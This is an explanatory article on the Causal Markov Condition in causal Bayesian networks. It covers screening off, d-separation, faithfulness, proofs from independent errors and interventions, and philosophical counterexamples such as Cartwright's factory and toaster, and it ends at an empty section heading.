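# The Causal Markov Condition and its counterexamples: when Bayesian networks can and cannot be used for causal reasoning

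## What the Causal Markov Condition says

The Causal Markov Condition is the principle that, given a variable's direct causes, nothing except the variable's own effects provides further information about it. For instance, a falling barometer often precedes a storm, but a forecaster who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. Many methods in statistics, epidemiology, economics and computer science depend on this principle. Researchers draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, attach probabilities to them, and use them to work out what a treatment or policy would do. Where the condition fails, a correct causal diagram implies that some variables are probabilistically independent when they are not.

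The idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's book *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956. The statisticians Kiiveri, Speed and Carlin stated a version of the modern condition in 1984. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, then built programmes of causal inference around it. The name comes from Markov processes, in which a system's future depends on its present state but not on how it reached that state. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples since at least the 1980s and still debate them.

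### The theatre troupe

Reichenbach's own example is a small touring theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady each occasionally fall seriously ill, and an understudy goes on instead. The two usually eat together, and occasionally a restaurant serves them tainted food. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not.

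The leading lady and the leading man then each have a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17 of being ill. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill with probability 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289. The actual probability is 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.073, about two and a half times as high.

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 to get 0.64 is valid only if, given the state of the food, one actor's illness has no bearing on the other's. In Reichenbach's term, the food "screens off" the leading lady's illness from the leading man's. Someone who knows nothing about the meal should raise the probability that he is ill from 0.17 to 0.43 (0.073 divided by 0.17) on hearing that she is ill. But someone who already knows that the food was bad should put that probability at 0.8, and hearing about her illness should not change it.

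Reichenbach generalized this in his Common Cause Principle, which says that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause that screens them off from one another. In his version, the absence of the cause also screens them off, and each event is more probable with the cause than without it. Together these conditions entail the correlation, which is why Reichenbach took the common cause to explain it. The principle applies to kinds of events, so a single joint occurrence need not have a common cause. On a night when both actors are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is 0.064 / 0.073, or about 0.877, so about one such night in eight is a coincidence.

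### Graphs, networks and three ways to state the condition

A causal graph has variables as its nodes and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly causes. One variable directly causes another, relative to the graph, if it does so by some route that does not pass through any other variable in the graph. No chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. A Bayesian network is a DAG together with a probability table for each variable given its parents.

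A standard example comes from Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*. It is a causal graph with five variables and five arrows. The season influences whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery.

In its screening-off form, the Causal Markov Condition says that each variable is independent of all its non-descendants given its parents. Written out, if X is any variable and Y any set of variables that are not descendants of X, then P(X | parents of X, Y) = P(X | parents of X). Going through the sprinkler graph variable by variable yields this list:

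| Variable | Parents | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Season | none | nothing, since every other variable is its effect |
| Rain | season | independent of the sprinkler, given the season |
| Sprinkler | season | independent of rain, given the season |
| Wet pavement | rain, sprinkler | independent of the season, given rain and sprinkler |
| Slippery pavement | wet pavement | independent of season, rain and sprinkler, given wetness |

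The factorization form says the same thing as an equation: the joint probability of all the variables is the product of the probability of each one given its parents. For the sprinkler graph,

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

The two forms are equivalent because any joint probability can be written as a product in which each variable is conditional on all those before it in some order. If the order puts causes before effects, then every variable's parents come before it and none of its descendants do. The screening-off form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, then lets one drop every conditioning variable except the parents. Even in this small example, with four seasons and four yes-or-no variables, the factors above need only 17 independent numbers, while a full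 table of joint probabilities needs 63.

The condition's remaining form relies on d-separation, a graphical test that Pearl and his students developed in the 1980s. The test identifies which other independences follow from those listed in the table. A path between two variables can run along arrows or against them. A set of known variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain (→ m →) or a fork (← m →) whose middle variable m is in Z, or a collider (→ m ←) where neither m nor any descendant of m is in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and the condition requires X and Y to be independent given Z.

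Two paths connect rain and the sprinkler. One runs through the season, which is a fork, so knowing the season blocks it. The other runs through the wet pavement, which is a collider, so it is blocked as long as the pavement's condition is unknown. Rain and sprinkler are therefore independent given the season alone. Learning that the pavement is also slippery makes them dependent, because slipperiness is a descendant of the collider and conditioning on it opens the second path. This matches common sense, since if the pavement is slippery and it has not rained, the sprinkler is more likely to have been on. The test also gives independences that the table does not list. For example, the season is irrelevant to slipperiness once both rain and sprinkler are known.

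### Why a Bayesian network need not be causal

The mathematics so far does not require the arrows to represent causes. Pearl's chapter gives a procedure for building a Bayesian network from any joint distribution over a finite list of variables. The variables can be put in any order. Each variable then receives arrows from a smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from the other earlier ones. The resulting network always represents the distribution correctly. For example, an order that starts with slipperiness and ends with the season would produce arrows running from the state of the pavement to the weather, but every probability computed from the network would still be right.

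The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and they imply no other independence. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and no amount of observational data on their variables can distinguish them from independences alone. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two directed acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined by an arrow. The graph A → B ← C has such a collider at B, so no other graph on these variables is equivalent to it. It implies that A and C are independent, but they usually become dependent given B, which is the reverse of the pattern in the other three graphs.

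In the theatre troupe example, the graph "lady ill → food tainted → man ill" can reproduce every joint probability of the original network. Its tables, computed from the figures above, give a probability of 0.17 that the lady is ill, 0.47 that the food is tainted if she is ill and 0.024 if she is not, and, as before, 0.8 that the man is ill if the food is tainted and 0.1 if it is not. But the two graphs give different results if a rival slips the leading lady a drug that makes her ill. Under the original graph, the leading man's probability of illness stays at 0.17, because nothing that happens to her affects the food. Under the new graph, with its arrows read as causes, his probability rises to 0.43, because her illness makes the food more likely to be tainted.

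Reading the arrows as causes therefore adds a further claim, the Causal Markov Condition. Scheines makes this distinction in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*. The Markov condition alone is a mathematical connection between graphs and probabilities, and one could have chosen a different connection. The causal version is the claim that this connection is the correct one when the arrows mean direct causation. Every distribution has at least one Bayesian network, and under this condition the graph of the actual causes is one of them.

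### From the condition to the Common Cause Principle

The Causal Markov Condition implies a general form of Reichenbach's principle, which allows several common causes with many values each. Suppose that X and Y correlate and that neither causes the other. If every path between them contained a collider, they would be d-separated without conditioning on anything, and the condition would make them independent. So at least one path has no collider. If all the arrows on that path pointed the same way, one variable would be a cause of the other. The path must therefore run against the arrows from X to a third variable and then along the arrows to Y, which makes the third variable a common cause. The complete set of common causes also screens X off from Y, though the proof takes some care because a common cause on one path may be a collider on another.

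The condition is more exact than the principle about *which* variables screen off a correlation. If a broken refrigerator taints the troupe's food, the refrigerator is also a common cause of the two illnesses, but it need not screen them off from each other. Knowing that it broke leaves open whether the food went bad, and one actor's illness is still evidence that it did. Likewise, when two effects share two separate common causes, conditioning on one should leave a correlation due to the other. A correlation that survives conditioning on *a* common cause is therefore not necessarily a counterexample to the condition.

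### Causal sufficiency and faithfulness

The condition is meant to hold only for causally sufficient sets of variables. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* defines a set as causally sufficient when it includes every direct cause of two variables in the set. If the sprinkler example omits the season, which affects both rain and sprinkler use, the graph shows the two as unconnected causes of a wet pavement. They will still correlate, because rain goes with wet months and the sprinkler with dry ones. Omitting the sprinkler instead does no harm, because it directly causes only one of the remaining variables, and the season then gets an arrow straight to the pavement. Scheines makes the same point about a graph in which smoking causes both stained fingers and lung cancer. The graph can omit asbestos and whatever happens in the lungs between the smoke and the tumour, but it would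 have to include a gene that caused both smoking and cancer.

*Causation, Prediction, and Search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, 1993), which gave the condition its best-known formulation, explicitly does not assume it for sets of variables that are not causally sufficient. In general, a set must be causally sufficient for the condition to hold, though there are exceptions when an omitted cause happens to leave no statistical trace. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025), the live dispute is over whether sufficiency is also enough. Pearl holds that the Markov property holds again once the graph includes the latent variables, meaning the unmeasured ones that affect the measured ones. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the statistician Philip Dawid have denied that this always works, and Beckers agrees with them.

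The Causal Markov Condition is often assumed together with faithfulness, but the two are distinct. The condition implies only independences, so it never implies that two variables depend on each other, even when an arrow joins them. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the only independences are those the condition implies. The philosopher David Papineau describes causal inference as resting on two principles of this kind, one for inferring causal connection from correlation and the other for inferring the absence of causal connection from the absence of correlation.

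Faithfulness fails when causal influences cancel. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods for finding causal graphs in data, gives a compact example. Let X influence Z both directly and by way of Y, according to the equations

Y = αX + ε₁ and Z = βY − αβX + ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent error terms, standing for all the influences that the graph leaves out. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = βε₁ + ε₂. X has dropped out. It is a cause of Z twice over, and yet the two are independent. Scheines uses a homelier case of Cartwright's, in which smoking damages health but (absurdly, as he admits) also leads people to exercise, which improves it. If the two effects balanced exactly, smokers would be as healthy as anyone else.

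Such a case does not violate the Causal Markov Condition, because the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables and so the condition requires no independence. How common such cases are is disputed. Pearl thinks exact cancellation is unlikely in practice because it requires precisely tuned numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997, revised 2018) expresses less confidence, and gives the example of a gene that codes for a protein while suppressing another gene that codes for the same protein. It also reports that Cartwright and Andersen think such cases are widespread.

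### What people use the networks for

How much a failure of the condition matters depends on what the network is for. The oldest use is computing the probability of something unobserved, such as a disease, from observations, such as a patient's symptoms. Any graph with the right independences works for this, whichever way its arrows point. The condition matters here only because people usually build such networks from what they know about causes. Pearl argues that they are right to do so, because people judge more reliably whether one thing causes another than whether two things are independent given a third.

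Predicting the effect of an intervention, a change that sets a variable from outside, asks for more. To find out what happens if someone switches the sprinkler on, one deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, drops the factor P(sprinkler | season) from the product, sets the sprinkler to "on" wherever else it appears, and keeps the remaining factors as they were:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on) × P(slippery | wet).

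The answer differs from the one we would reach after *seeing* that the sprinkler is on, because that is evidence of a dry season. The calculation requires the true causal graph, the factorization, and the assumption that switching on the sprinkler does not disturb the other mechanisms.

Discovering causes from data relies most heavily on the condition, because the graph is unknown. Algorithms such as PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, test which variables are independent given which others, and return all the graphs that would imply that pattern. They infer the directions of arrows mainly from colliders. Suppose X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y, and each is statistically dependent on Y. Then the only graph on those three variables that fits is X → Y ← Z. This inference assumes the Causal Markov Condition, faithfulness and, in this simple version, causal sufficiency.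 If hidden common causes are possible, X and Y might share one, and Y and Z another, with no arrows among the three.

### What would count as a counterexample

Under these definitions, a counterexample to the Causal Markov Condition is a causally sufficient set of variables, with a correct graph of the causal relations among them, in which some variable still depends on a non-descendant conditional on its parents. A correlation between rain and the sprinkler is therefore not a counterexample if the graph omits the season, their common cause. Spirtes says that a correlation produced by an unrepresented earlier cause does not violate the condition, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines thought that most of the philosophers' criticisms failed because they left out relevant latent variables. Variables that overlap in meaning cannot provide a counterexample either, since they correlate for reasons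 unrelated to causation.

The condition risks becoming impossible to refute if its defenders can explain any awkward correlation by positing a hidden common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Common Cause Principle reports a theorem, due to Gyenis and Rédei, that the mathematics always permits this reply. Any classical probability space can be embedded in a larger one in which every correlated pair of events has a third event that meets all of Reichenbach's probabilistic requirements for a common cause. The theorem does not show that the hidden event exists in the world or causes anything, but it does mean that statistics alone cannot refute the principle. A critic needs independent grounds for saying that no further common cause exists, whether by stipulating it in an imagined case or by appealing to physical limits on where a cause could be.

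How much a counterexample matters also depends on what kind of claim the condition is, which its defenders disagree about. Pearl presents it as a theorem about systems in which each variable is a function of its parents and an independent error term. No observation can refute a theorem, so a counterexample could only show that some real system does not meet its premises. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition more like an empirical assumption about well-chosen, large-scale variables, supported by the many systems that obey it. An actual system that violated it would count against their view much more than a merely conceivable one. On a third view, the condition is a default rule that a reasoner follows until there is evidence against it in a particular case. Someone who holds this view can accept genuine counterexamples, but needs to know how common they are and how to recognise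 them.

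## Proofs from determinism and independent errors

The usual argument for the Causal Markov Condition is a theorem that Pearl and Verma published in 1991. According to the theorem, the condition holds if each variable in a causal graph is a function of its parents and its own error term, the graph has no loops, and the error terms are independent of one another. The functions and the error distributions can take any form. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, Pearl calls the proof "immediate" and adds that some version of the theorem may well have appeared earlier.

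### The proof

For each variable X, write X = f(parents of X, U), where U is X's own error term.

1. Because the graph has no loops, one can list the variables with causes before effects. The first variable depends only on its own error. Substituting down the list turns every variable into a function of its own error and the errors of its ancestors.
2. Pick any variable X. It is not an ancestor of its parents, nor of any other non-descendant, so its error U appears in none of their formulas. They are all functions of the other errors.
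3. U is independent of the other errors taken together, and so of anything computed from them. It is therefore independent of the parents and the other non-descendants jointly, and it remains independent of those other non-descendants when one learns the parents' values.
4. For someone who knows the parents' values, X depends on U alone. So X is independent of its other non-descendants given its parents, which is what the condition requires.

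In step 3 the errors must be independent as a group, not just in pairs. Suppose that someone tosses two fair coins and a bell rings if they match. Any two of these three outcomes are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. If three errors were related in this way, and three variables with no arrows between them each equaled their own error, the graph would imply that the first two variables carry no information about the third, when in fact they would determine it.

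The first three variables of the sprinkler graph show the proof at work. Pearl writes their equations in terms of unusual events that trigger or prevent each outcome. With the four seasons merged into a wet half and a dry half of the year, the equations are:

rain = (wet season or *a*) and not *b*

sprinkler on = (dry season or *c*) and not *d*

Here *a* brings rain in the dry season and *b* prevents rain. *c* turns the sprinkler on in the wet season and *d* keeps it off. For illustration, let the two seasons be equally likely, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be independent with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4.

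In the wet season, the first equation reduces to "not *b*", which has probability 0.6, and the second to "*c* and not *d*", which has probability 0.06. These share no error, so rain and sprinkler occur together with probability 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036, and learning that it rains leaves the sprinkler's probability at 0.06. The same reasoning works for the dry season. If the season is unknown, learning that it rains lowers the sprinkler's probability from 0.33 to 0.15, because rain is evidence that it is the wet half of the year.

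Now let *b* and *d* be the same event, a drought that stops the rain and also brings a ban on sprinklers. In the wet season, it then rains exactly when there is no drought, and the sprinkler is on when *c* occurs and there is no drought. The probability that it rains and the sprinkler is on is 0.06 instead of 0.036, and conditioning on rain raises the sprinkler's probability from 0.06 to 0.1. The season therefore no longer screens off rain from the sprinkler. Adding the drought to the graph as a second common cause restores the Causal Markov Condition.

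Loops cause a different problem. In another of Pearl's examples, the quantity of a product that households buy depends on its price and their income, while the price depends on the quantity and on wages. Solving the two equations gives a price that contains the error from the quantity equation, so step 2 fails. Price and income are the parents of quantity, and wages are not among its effects. But wages help predict quantity even when we know the price and income, because a high price combined with low wages suggests strong demand.

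### The converse

The theorem also holds in reverse. In *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models*, Allen, Barrett and colleagues (2016) state both directions before looking for a quantum counterpart. A probability distribution satisfies the condition for a graph exactly when each variable can be modelled as a deterministic function of its parents and an extra, independent cause of its own. Pearl credits Druzdzel and Simon (1993) with showing that every Bayesian network has such a deterministic model.

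The construction draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each variable. In the wet season, it rains if rain's number is below 0.6, and in the dry season, if that number is below 0.12. The sprinkler works the same way with its own number. Because the draws are independent, the joint probability is the product that the factorization form requires. A variable with more than two possible values needs only more cut-off points.

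More than one deterministic model can produce these probabilities. For example, they would be the same if dry-season rain fell when the number was *above* 0.88. A process with real chance in it could also produce the same table, so data that fit the condition are no evidence for the theorem's premises.

### The charge of circularity

The usual justification for assuming independent errors is that the set of variables is causally sufficient. If the errors of X and Y had a common cause, that cause would also be a common cause of X and Y, and a causally sufficient set would already include it. If X's error caused Y's error, X's error would itself be a common cause of X and Y. The errors in a causally sufficient set therefore have no causal connection with each other.

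But the proof requires the errors to be probabilistically independent. A lack of causal connection guarantees this only if causally unconnected things are uncorrelated, which is the core of the Common Cause Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the Causal Markov Condition cannot be used to justify the Common Cause Principle, because both involve comparable assumptions. Pearl explicitly derives the independence of errors from Reichenbach's "no correlation without causation" and a commitment to include every cause of two or more variables.

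The charge is correct, but the theorem still connects two parts of Reichenbach's principle that Allen and colleagues separate. The qualitative part is that correlated variables have some causal connection. The quantitative part is that, when a correlation is due purely to common causes, the complete set of those causes screens it off. The theorem shows that the qualitative part and determinism together imply the quantitative part.

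In the theatre troupe example, the qualitative part implies only that something connects the two actors' illnesses. If the food is their only common cause and the world is deterministic, then the other factors that determine whether the leading lady falls ill must be separate from those that determine whether the leading man does. The qualitative part then implies that these separate factors are independent, so the food screens off the illnesses from each other. Allen and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts determinism, the qualitative part and a particular causal graph would be irrational to hold degrees of belief that violate the condition for that graph.

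The qualitative part is hard to give up because without it, as they point out, nobody could regard two experiments as independent or treat one team's result as independent confirmation of another's. This is a reason to want the principle, but it doesn't prove it. Critics dispute even the qualitative part, with examples such as unrelated quantities that both rise over time. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward try to base the principle on the effects of interventions instead.

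The theorem also implies that if a graph is correct, loop-free and causally sufficient, counterexamples to the condition can arise only when causes don't fully determine some of their effects or when causally unconnected things are correlated.

### A modelling rule or a claim about the world

Pearl draws a different conclusion from this than Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines do. He treats the condition as a test of whether a model includes enough variables. He takes dependent errors to mean that the modeller has omitted a common cause, and should either add it or mark the dependence with a double-headed arrow. Pearl thinks this makes models easier to build, because people can often judge whether some omitted factor influences two variables. For example, they take the price of beans in China to be independent of traffic in Los Angeles because they can think of no common cause.

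Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition as an empirical assumption, which affects how one answers imaginary counterexamples. Cartwright describes a factory that uses a probabilistic process that produces a pollutant whenever it produces a chemical. Glymour objected that no such factory exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this objection fair if the condition is a generalization about the actual world, but not if it is meant as a conceptual truth about causes and probabilities.

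On Pearl's reading, the factory does not refute the theorem, since it does not meet the theorem's premises. Only the empirical reading includes a claim about how often real systems meet those premises.

### Replacing determinism with independent chances

Determinism is the more doubtful premise on physical grounds. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, acknowledge that it conflicts with the commonly accepted interpretation of quantum mechanics. They still consider it a helpful framework for everyday causes, because quantum laws mainly concern very small things. Even in a deterministic world, a coarse description of the causes may not determine the effects.

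In 2005 the philosopher Daniel Steel argued that the theorem does not need determinism. Drouet, in *Is determinism more favorable than indeterminism for the causal Markov condition?*, sets out the argument and an example of Steel's, the "quantum car". When the driver turns the key, the car has an irreducible 0.85 probability of starting. Steel represents this as

car starts = key turned × U,

where each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and U is 1 with probability 0.85. U is not a hidden fact about the engine. It simply records how the chance turned out. With such variables, any chancy system can take the form of a set of functions, and the proof goes through as before if all the U variables are independent and the graph has no loops.

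Drouet accepts this theorem but rejects Steel's description of it, that the condition holds for any loop-free system with independent exogenous variables. In standard usage, an exogenous variable is a variable in the graph that has no causes in the graph. Cartwright's factory has only one, whether the factory is operating, so its exogenous variables are trivially independent. But the condition fails, because on a day when the factory operates, the chemical and the pollutant appear together with probability 0.8, not the 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 that the condition requires.

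The dispute is partly about words, but it helps to show that the proof allows chance as long as each effect has a separate and independent source of it. In Steel's format, the factory has one error term U for the chemical and another for the pollutant. The two always take the same value, so they are not independent, and the theorem does not apply. Causal sufficiency cannot guarantee independence, because it rules out only common causes of the errors, and a variable that merely records a chance outcome is not an omitted cause.

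Drouet sees a better idea in Steel's approach. Ordinary error terms combine omitted causes, measurement errors and genuine randomness. She proposes a separate term for each, including one for every cause that acts only with some probability. A system is then deterministic if it has no terms for such causes.

### From probabilities to shortest descriptions

The theorem has an analogue that does not involve probability. Janzing and Schölkopf wanted to reason about single objects, such as two similar texts, where there is no repeated sample from which to estimate a correlation. They measure the information in an object by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. The information that two objects x and y share is, up to a constant,

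I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is the amount saved by describing them together. The algorithmic Markov condition is that, given the shortest description of its direct causes, an object shares no further information with its non-effects. Equivalently, the shortest description of all the objects consists of a description of how to generate each one from its direct causes.

In this framework, a long match need not indicate a causal connection. Suppose that two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits of π. A short program can generate these digits, so the two strings share little information, and the match could be a coincidence rather than a sign that the two people communicated. Background knowledge matters too. The genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal of information, and only similarity beyond what all human genomes have in common suggests a closer relationship.

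The proof is modelled on Pearl's. Each object is the output of a short program whose inputs are the object's direct causes and some additional data, and the additional data for different objects share no information. A program can then compute an object's non-effects without using that object's additional data. Computability replaces determinism as the assumption, and Janzing and Schölkopf find it hard to believe that a real mechanism could violate it.

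Janzing and Schölkopf take the independence of mechanisms as a first principle. They reject justifying it by the claim that similar mechanisms must have a common origin. They consider that argument circular too, because the claim is one of the things they derive.

Janzing and Schölkopf gain a way to choose between graphs that imply the same independences. Suppose that X is a two-way switch and Y is a measurement whose values form two equal bell curves, one for each position of the switch. The graph X → Y needs only the simple rule that the switch shifts the curve. The graph Y → X needs a two-humped distribution for Y and an S-shaped rule for the probability of each switch position given Y. The midpoint and steepness of that rule must match the position, spacing and width of the humps. Two unrelated mechanisms would be unlikely to match so closely, so they reject Y → X. The ordinary Causal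 Markov Condition cannot decide between the graphs, since neither implies any independence. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers have to use substitutes and judge how much shared information between mechanisms is too much.

### Causal networks as the best explanation

Another response to circularity is to stop trying to derive the condition from something more basic. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz treats causation as physicists treat force, as a theoretical concept that no single definition captures and that is justified by what it explains. In *Causality and Unification* (2015), he argues that causal networks are the best explanation of two statistical patterns.

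One of these is screening off. The position of a light switch correlates with whether the bulb is lit, but not once we know whether current is flowing. The causal explanation is that the current connects the switch to the bulb, so once the current is fixed, the switch makes no further difference. Schurz argues against two rival explanations. The first, that every correlation is a direct causal connection, does not explain why this one disappears. The second, that certain values of the current block a direct connection between switch and bulb, implies that the correlation disappears only for those values, but it disappears for all of them.

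Colliders produce the opposite of screening off, which Schurz calls "linking up". For instance, the height of the sun and the height of a tower become dependent given the length of the tower's shadow. Undirected connections could explain screening off, but Schurz needs directed arrows to explain why conditioning on a middle variable removes some correlations and creates others.

Schurz shows that the core axioms of such a theory have no empirical content, but that extended versions can be tested against data. The Causal Markov Condition alone excludes no probability distribution, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables fits any data. Adding faithfulness excludes some distributions, such as that of the coins and the bell. Every pair of these variables is independent, so a faithful graph would have no arrows. But a graph with no arrows implies that the three are independent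 as a group, which is false, so no graph satisfies both conditions. Requiring causes to come before their effects excludes more. If three variables are causally sufficient and two independent ones become dependent given the third, the third must come later than both.

This argument supports using causal networks where the two patterns occur, but it does not show that common causes always screen off their effects from each other. Schurz (2016) names indeterministic decay as the major counterexample and revises the theory to allow for common causes whose effects remain correlated even given the cause.

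### Causation as ancestry in a system of laws

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, accepts the mathematics of the Pearl–Verma theorem and uses it to say what causation is. He previously held that causal structure is nothing more than a pattern of correlations, but now rejects this view because faithfulness can fail, and the correlations then point to the wrong structure.

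Papineau replaces the Causal Markov Condition with what he calls Reichenbach's Principle. Under this principle, two correlated quantities have a causal link, meaning that one causes the other or they have a common cause. If a set of quantities does not screen off the correlation, some causal link must bypass that set. Papineau notes that this needs correcting for colliders, and the corrected version is close to the d-separation form of the Causal Markov Condition read backwards, from correlations to graphs. It differs more from the condition in its scope and in the reason he gives for it.

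Papineau proposes that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws with independent error terms. The independence of the errors gives causation its direction. In his example, hypertension (H) depends on weight (W) and anxiety (A):

W = e₁, A = e₂, H = aW + bA + e₃.

One can rearrange these equations so that weight and anxiety appear to depend on hypertension. The new equations fit the same facts, but the new error terms for weight and anxiety both contain e₃, so they are no longer independent. On Papineau's account, weight and anxiety are the causes because only the original order gives independent errors.

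The link between causes and correlations then follows from the theorem. Two quantities in such a system can correlate only if one descends from the other or they share an ancestor, which is what it means for them to be causally linked. The independence of errors needs no support from the Common Cause Principle, because it is part of what causation is. However, the principle then covers only quantities that such laws govern. Papineau says apparent counterexamples, such as parallel trends and quantum correlations, come from other kinds of structure and so are not evidence of causal links.

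The argument then depends on the claim that such systems lie behind every case of causation. Papineau supports this claim by analogy with physics, where standard explanations of processes such as the spread of heat also combine deterministic equations with independent microscopic starting conditions. He admits that one can contrive systems of equations whose independent errors give the wrong causal order. He would exclude them on the grounds that they are not real laws, cannot form part of larger systems of the same kind, or mix microscopic with large-scale quantities, but he leaves the details to a forthcoming book.

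Papineau also has to account for chance, since without determinism effects could be correlated even if everything that influences them were independent. He accepts that this happens in quantum experiments, but only under carefully controlled conditions. Particles normally interact with many large objects before anyone measures them, and the results of those interactions are generally independent. He therefore expects ordinary systems to show the same correlations as deterministic ones, and the principles of causal inference to remain reliable for them.

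## Arguments from intervention and randomized experiments

In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) start from the practical role of causes instead of from error terms. They argue that the causal Markov condition is implicit in the view that people can manipulate effects through their causes, so nobody can reject the condition without rejecting that view. They defend the condition but are sceptical about some of its applications.

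The argument from intervention starts from a view common among people who run experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Cook and Campbell, who wrote in 1979 that the typical causal claim is that "manipulation of a cause will result in the manipulation of an effect". Similar ideas are common in econometrics and in Pearl's work. Many philosophers dislike them because manipulating something is already a way of causing it, and because causation seems to have little to do with what humans can manipulate. Neither objection weakens the argument much, because it doesn't need to define causation in non-causal terms, and an intervention can be any suitable event, whether or not a person brings it about.

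### From manipulation to screening off

An intervention to test whether X affects Y must change X so that Y can change only as a result of the change in X. The intervention must therefore have no effect on Y that bypasses X, and it must not correlate with Y's other causes.

In the barometer example, air pressure influences both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, but the reading does not influence storms.

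1. People can use causes to manipulate their effects. Anyone who could change the air pressure could change the chance of a storm.
2. An intervention on a variable leaves its non-effects unchanged. The reading does not cause storms, so pushing the needle up or down leaves the chance of a storm where it was. This premise is a form of what Hausman and Woodward call modularity.
3. The unlisted causes of a variable act on it as an intervention would. On days with the same pressure the readings still differ a little, because of a sticky needle or a worn spring. If the graph is causally sufficient, these influences have no separate route to the storm, so they move the needle much as a meddling hand would.
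4. Therefore, at any given pressure, the chance of a storm does not vary with the reading.

Suppose storms follow 70% of low-pressure days, and the needle sticks at "fair" on 5% of those days. According to step 4, storms also follow 70% of the low-pressure days when the needle sticks.

Steps 1 and 2 concern what would happen if somebody intervened, while the Causal Markov Condition concerns probabilities in a system that everyone leaves alone. Only step 3 connects the two, through the claim that natural disturbances, such as a sticky needle, act like interventions.

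### Level invariance and modularity

Hausman and Woodward rely on two kinds of stability. An equation is level invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes on the variables on its right-hand side. A formula that predicts storms from barometer readings may work for years, but it is not level invariant, because it fails once someone starts pushing the needle. A formula that predicts storms from air pressure would still work if someone could change the pressure. Level invariance belongs with step 1 because it picks out the relations that people could exploit, which we can use to decide where to draw arrows.

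Modularity, used in step 2, is about interventions elsewhere in the system. If someone jams the barometer, the relation between pressure and readings breaks, but the relation between pressure and storms should still hold. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* contains a probabilistic version, in which the probability of each variable given its parents stays the same under any intervention on variables other than these. This version is equivalent to the rule used earlier for switching on the sprinkler, where one deletes a single factor from the product and keeps the rest. It also lets model-builders check each variable in turn by asking whether its listed parents are enough to shield it from interventions on everything else.

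Pearl's definition of a causal Bayesian network, in the opening chapter of *Causality*, lists modularity and the Markov condition as separate requirements. Hausman and Woodward try to derive the Markov condition from modularity.

Cartwright (2007) accepts part of Hausman and Woodward's position in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, a reply to them that first appeared in 2002. She agrees that a level-invariant equation is a true causal law, points to proofs of several versions of this claim, and thinks it useful for testing causal hypotheses. But she denies that our concept of a causal law requires every separate effect to be independently manipulable, and she complains that Hausman and Woodward shift between different senses of "intervention" and "invariance".

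Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, begins her argument against universal modularity with the example of a toaster. When the bread is done, a lever moves forward, which pushes the rack open and breaks the electrical circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but because the two are bolted together, nothing in the intact toaster can move the rack without also moving the lever.

A defender of modularity can reply that someone could undo the bolts and push the rack by hand. Cartwright thinks treating the bolting as one more cause confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts that make the toaster work as it does. On her view, undoing the bolts would produce a different machine with different causal laws, and she sees no reason why the right alternative machine must always be possible.

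She adds that universal modularity seems to rule out a bomb that nobody can defuse. Another example is a mechanism sealed in a vacuum, where nobody can break in to alter one part without altering all of them. A believer in modularity must say either that no one could build such a device or that whatever happens inside it is not causation. Modularity also requires C to have come about in a special way if it is to cause E, when one would expect whether C causes E to depend only on C and E.

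These are good reasons to doubt that every causal system is modular, but the toaster still satisfies the Causal Markov Condition. The lever's position determines both the position of the rack and the state of the circuit, so these two are independent conditional on the lever's position. The condition can therefore hold where modularity fails, but Hausman and Woodward's argument does not support it in systems whose parts cannot be intervened on separately.

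### Where the proof breaks down

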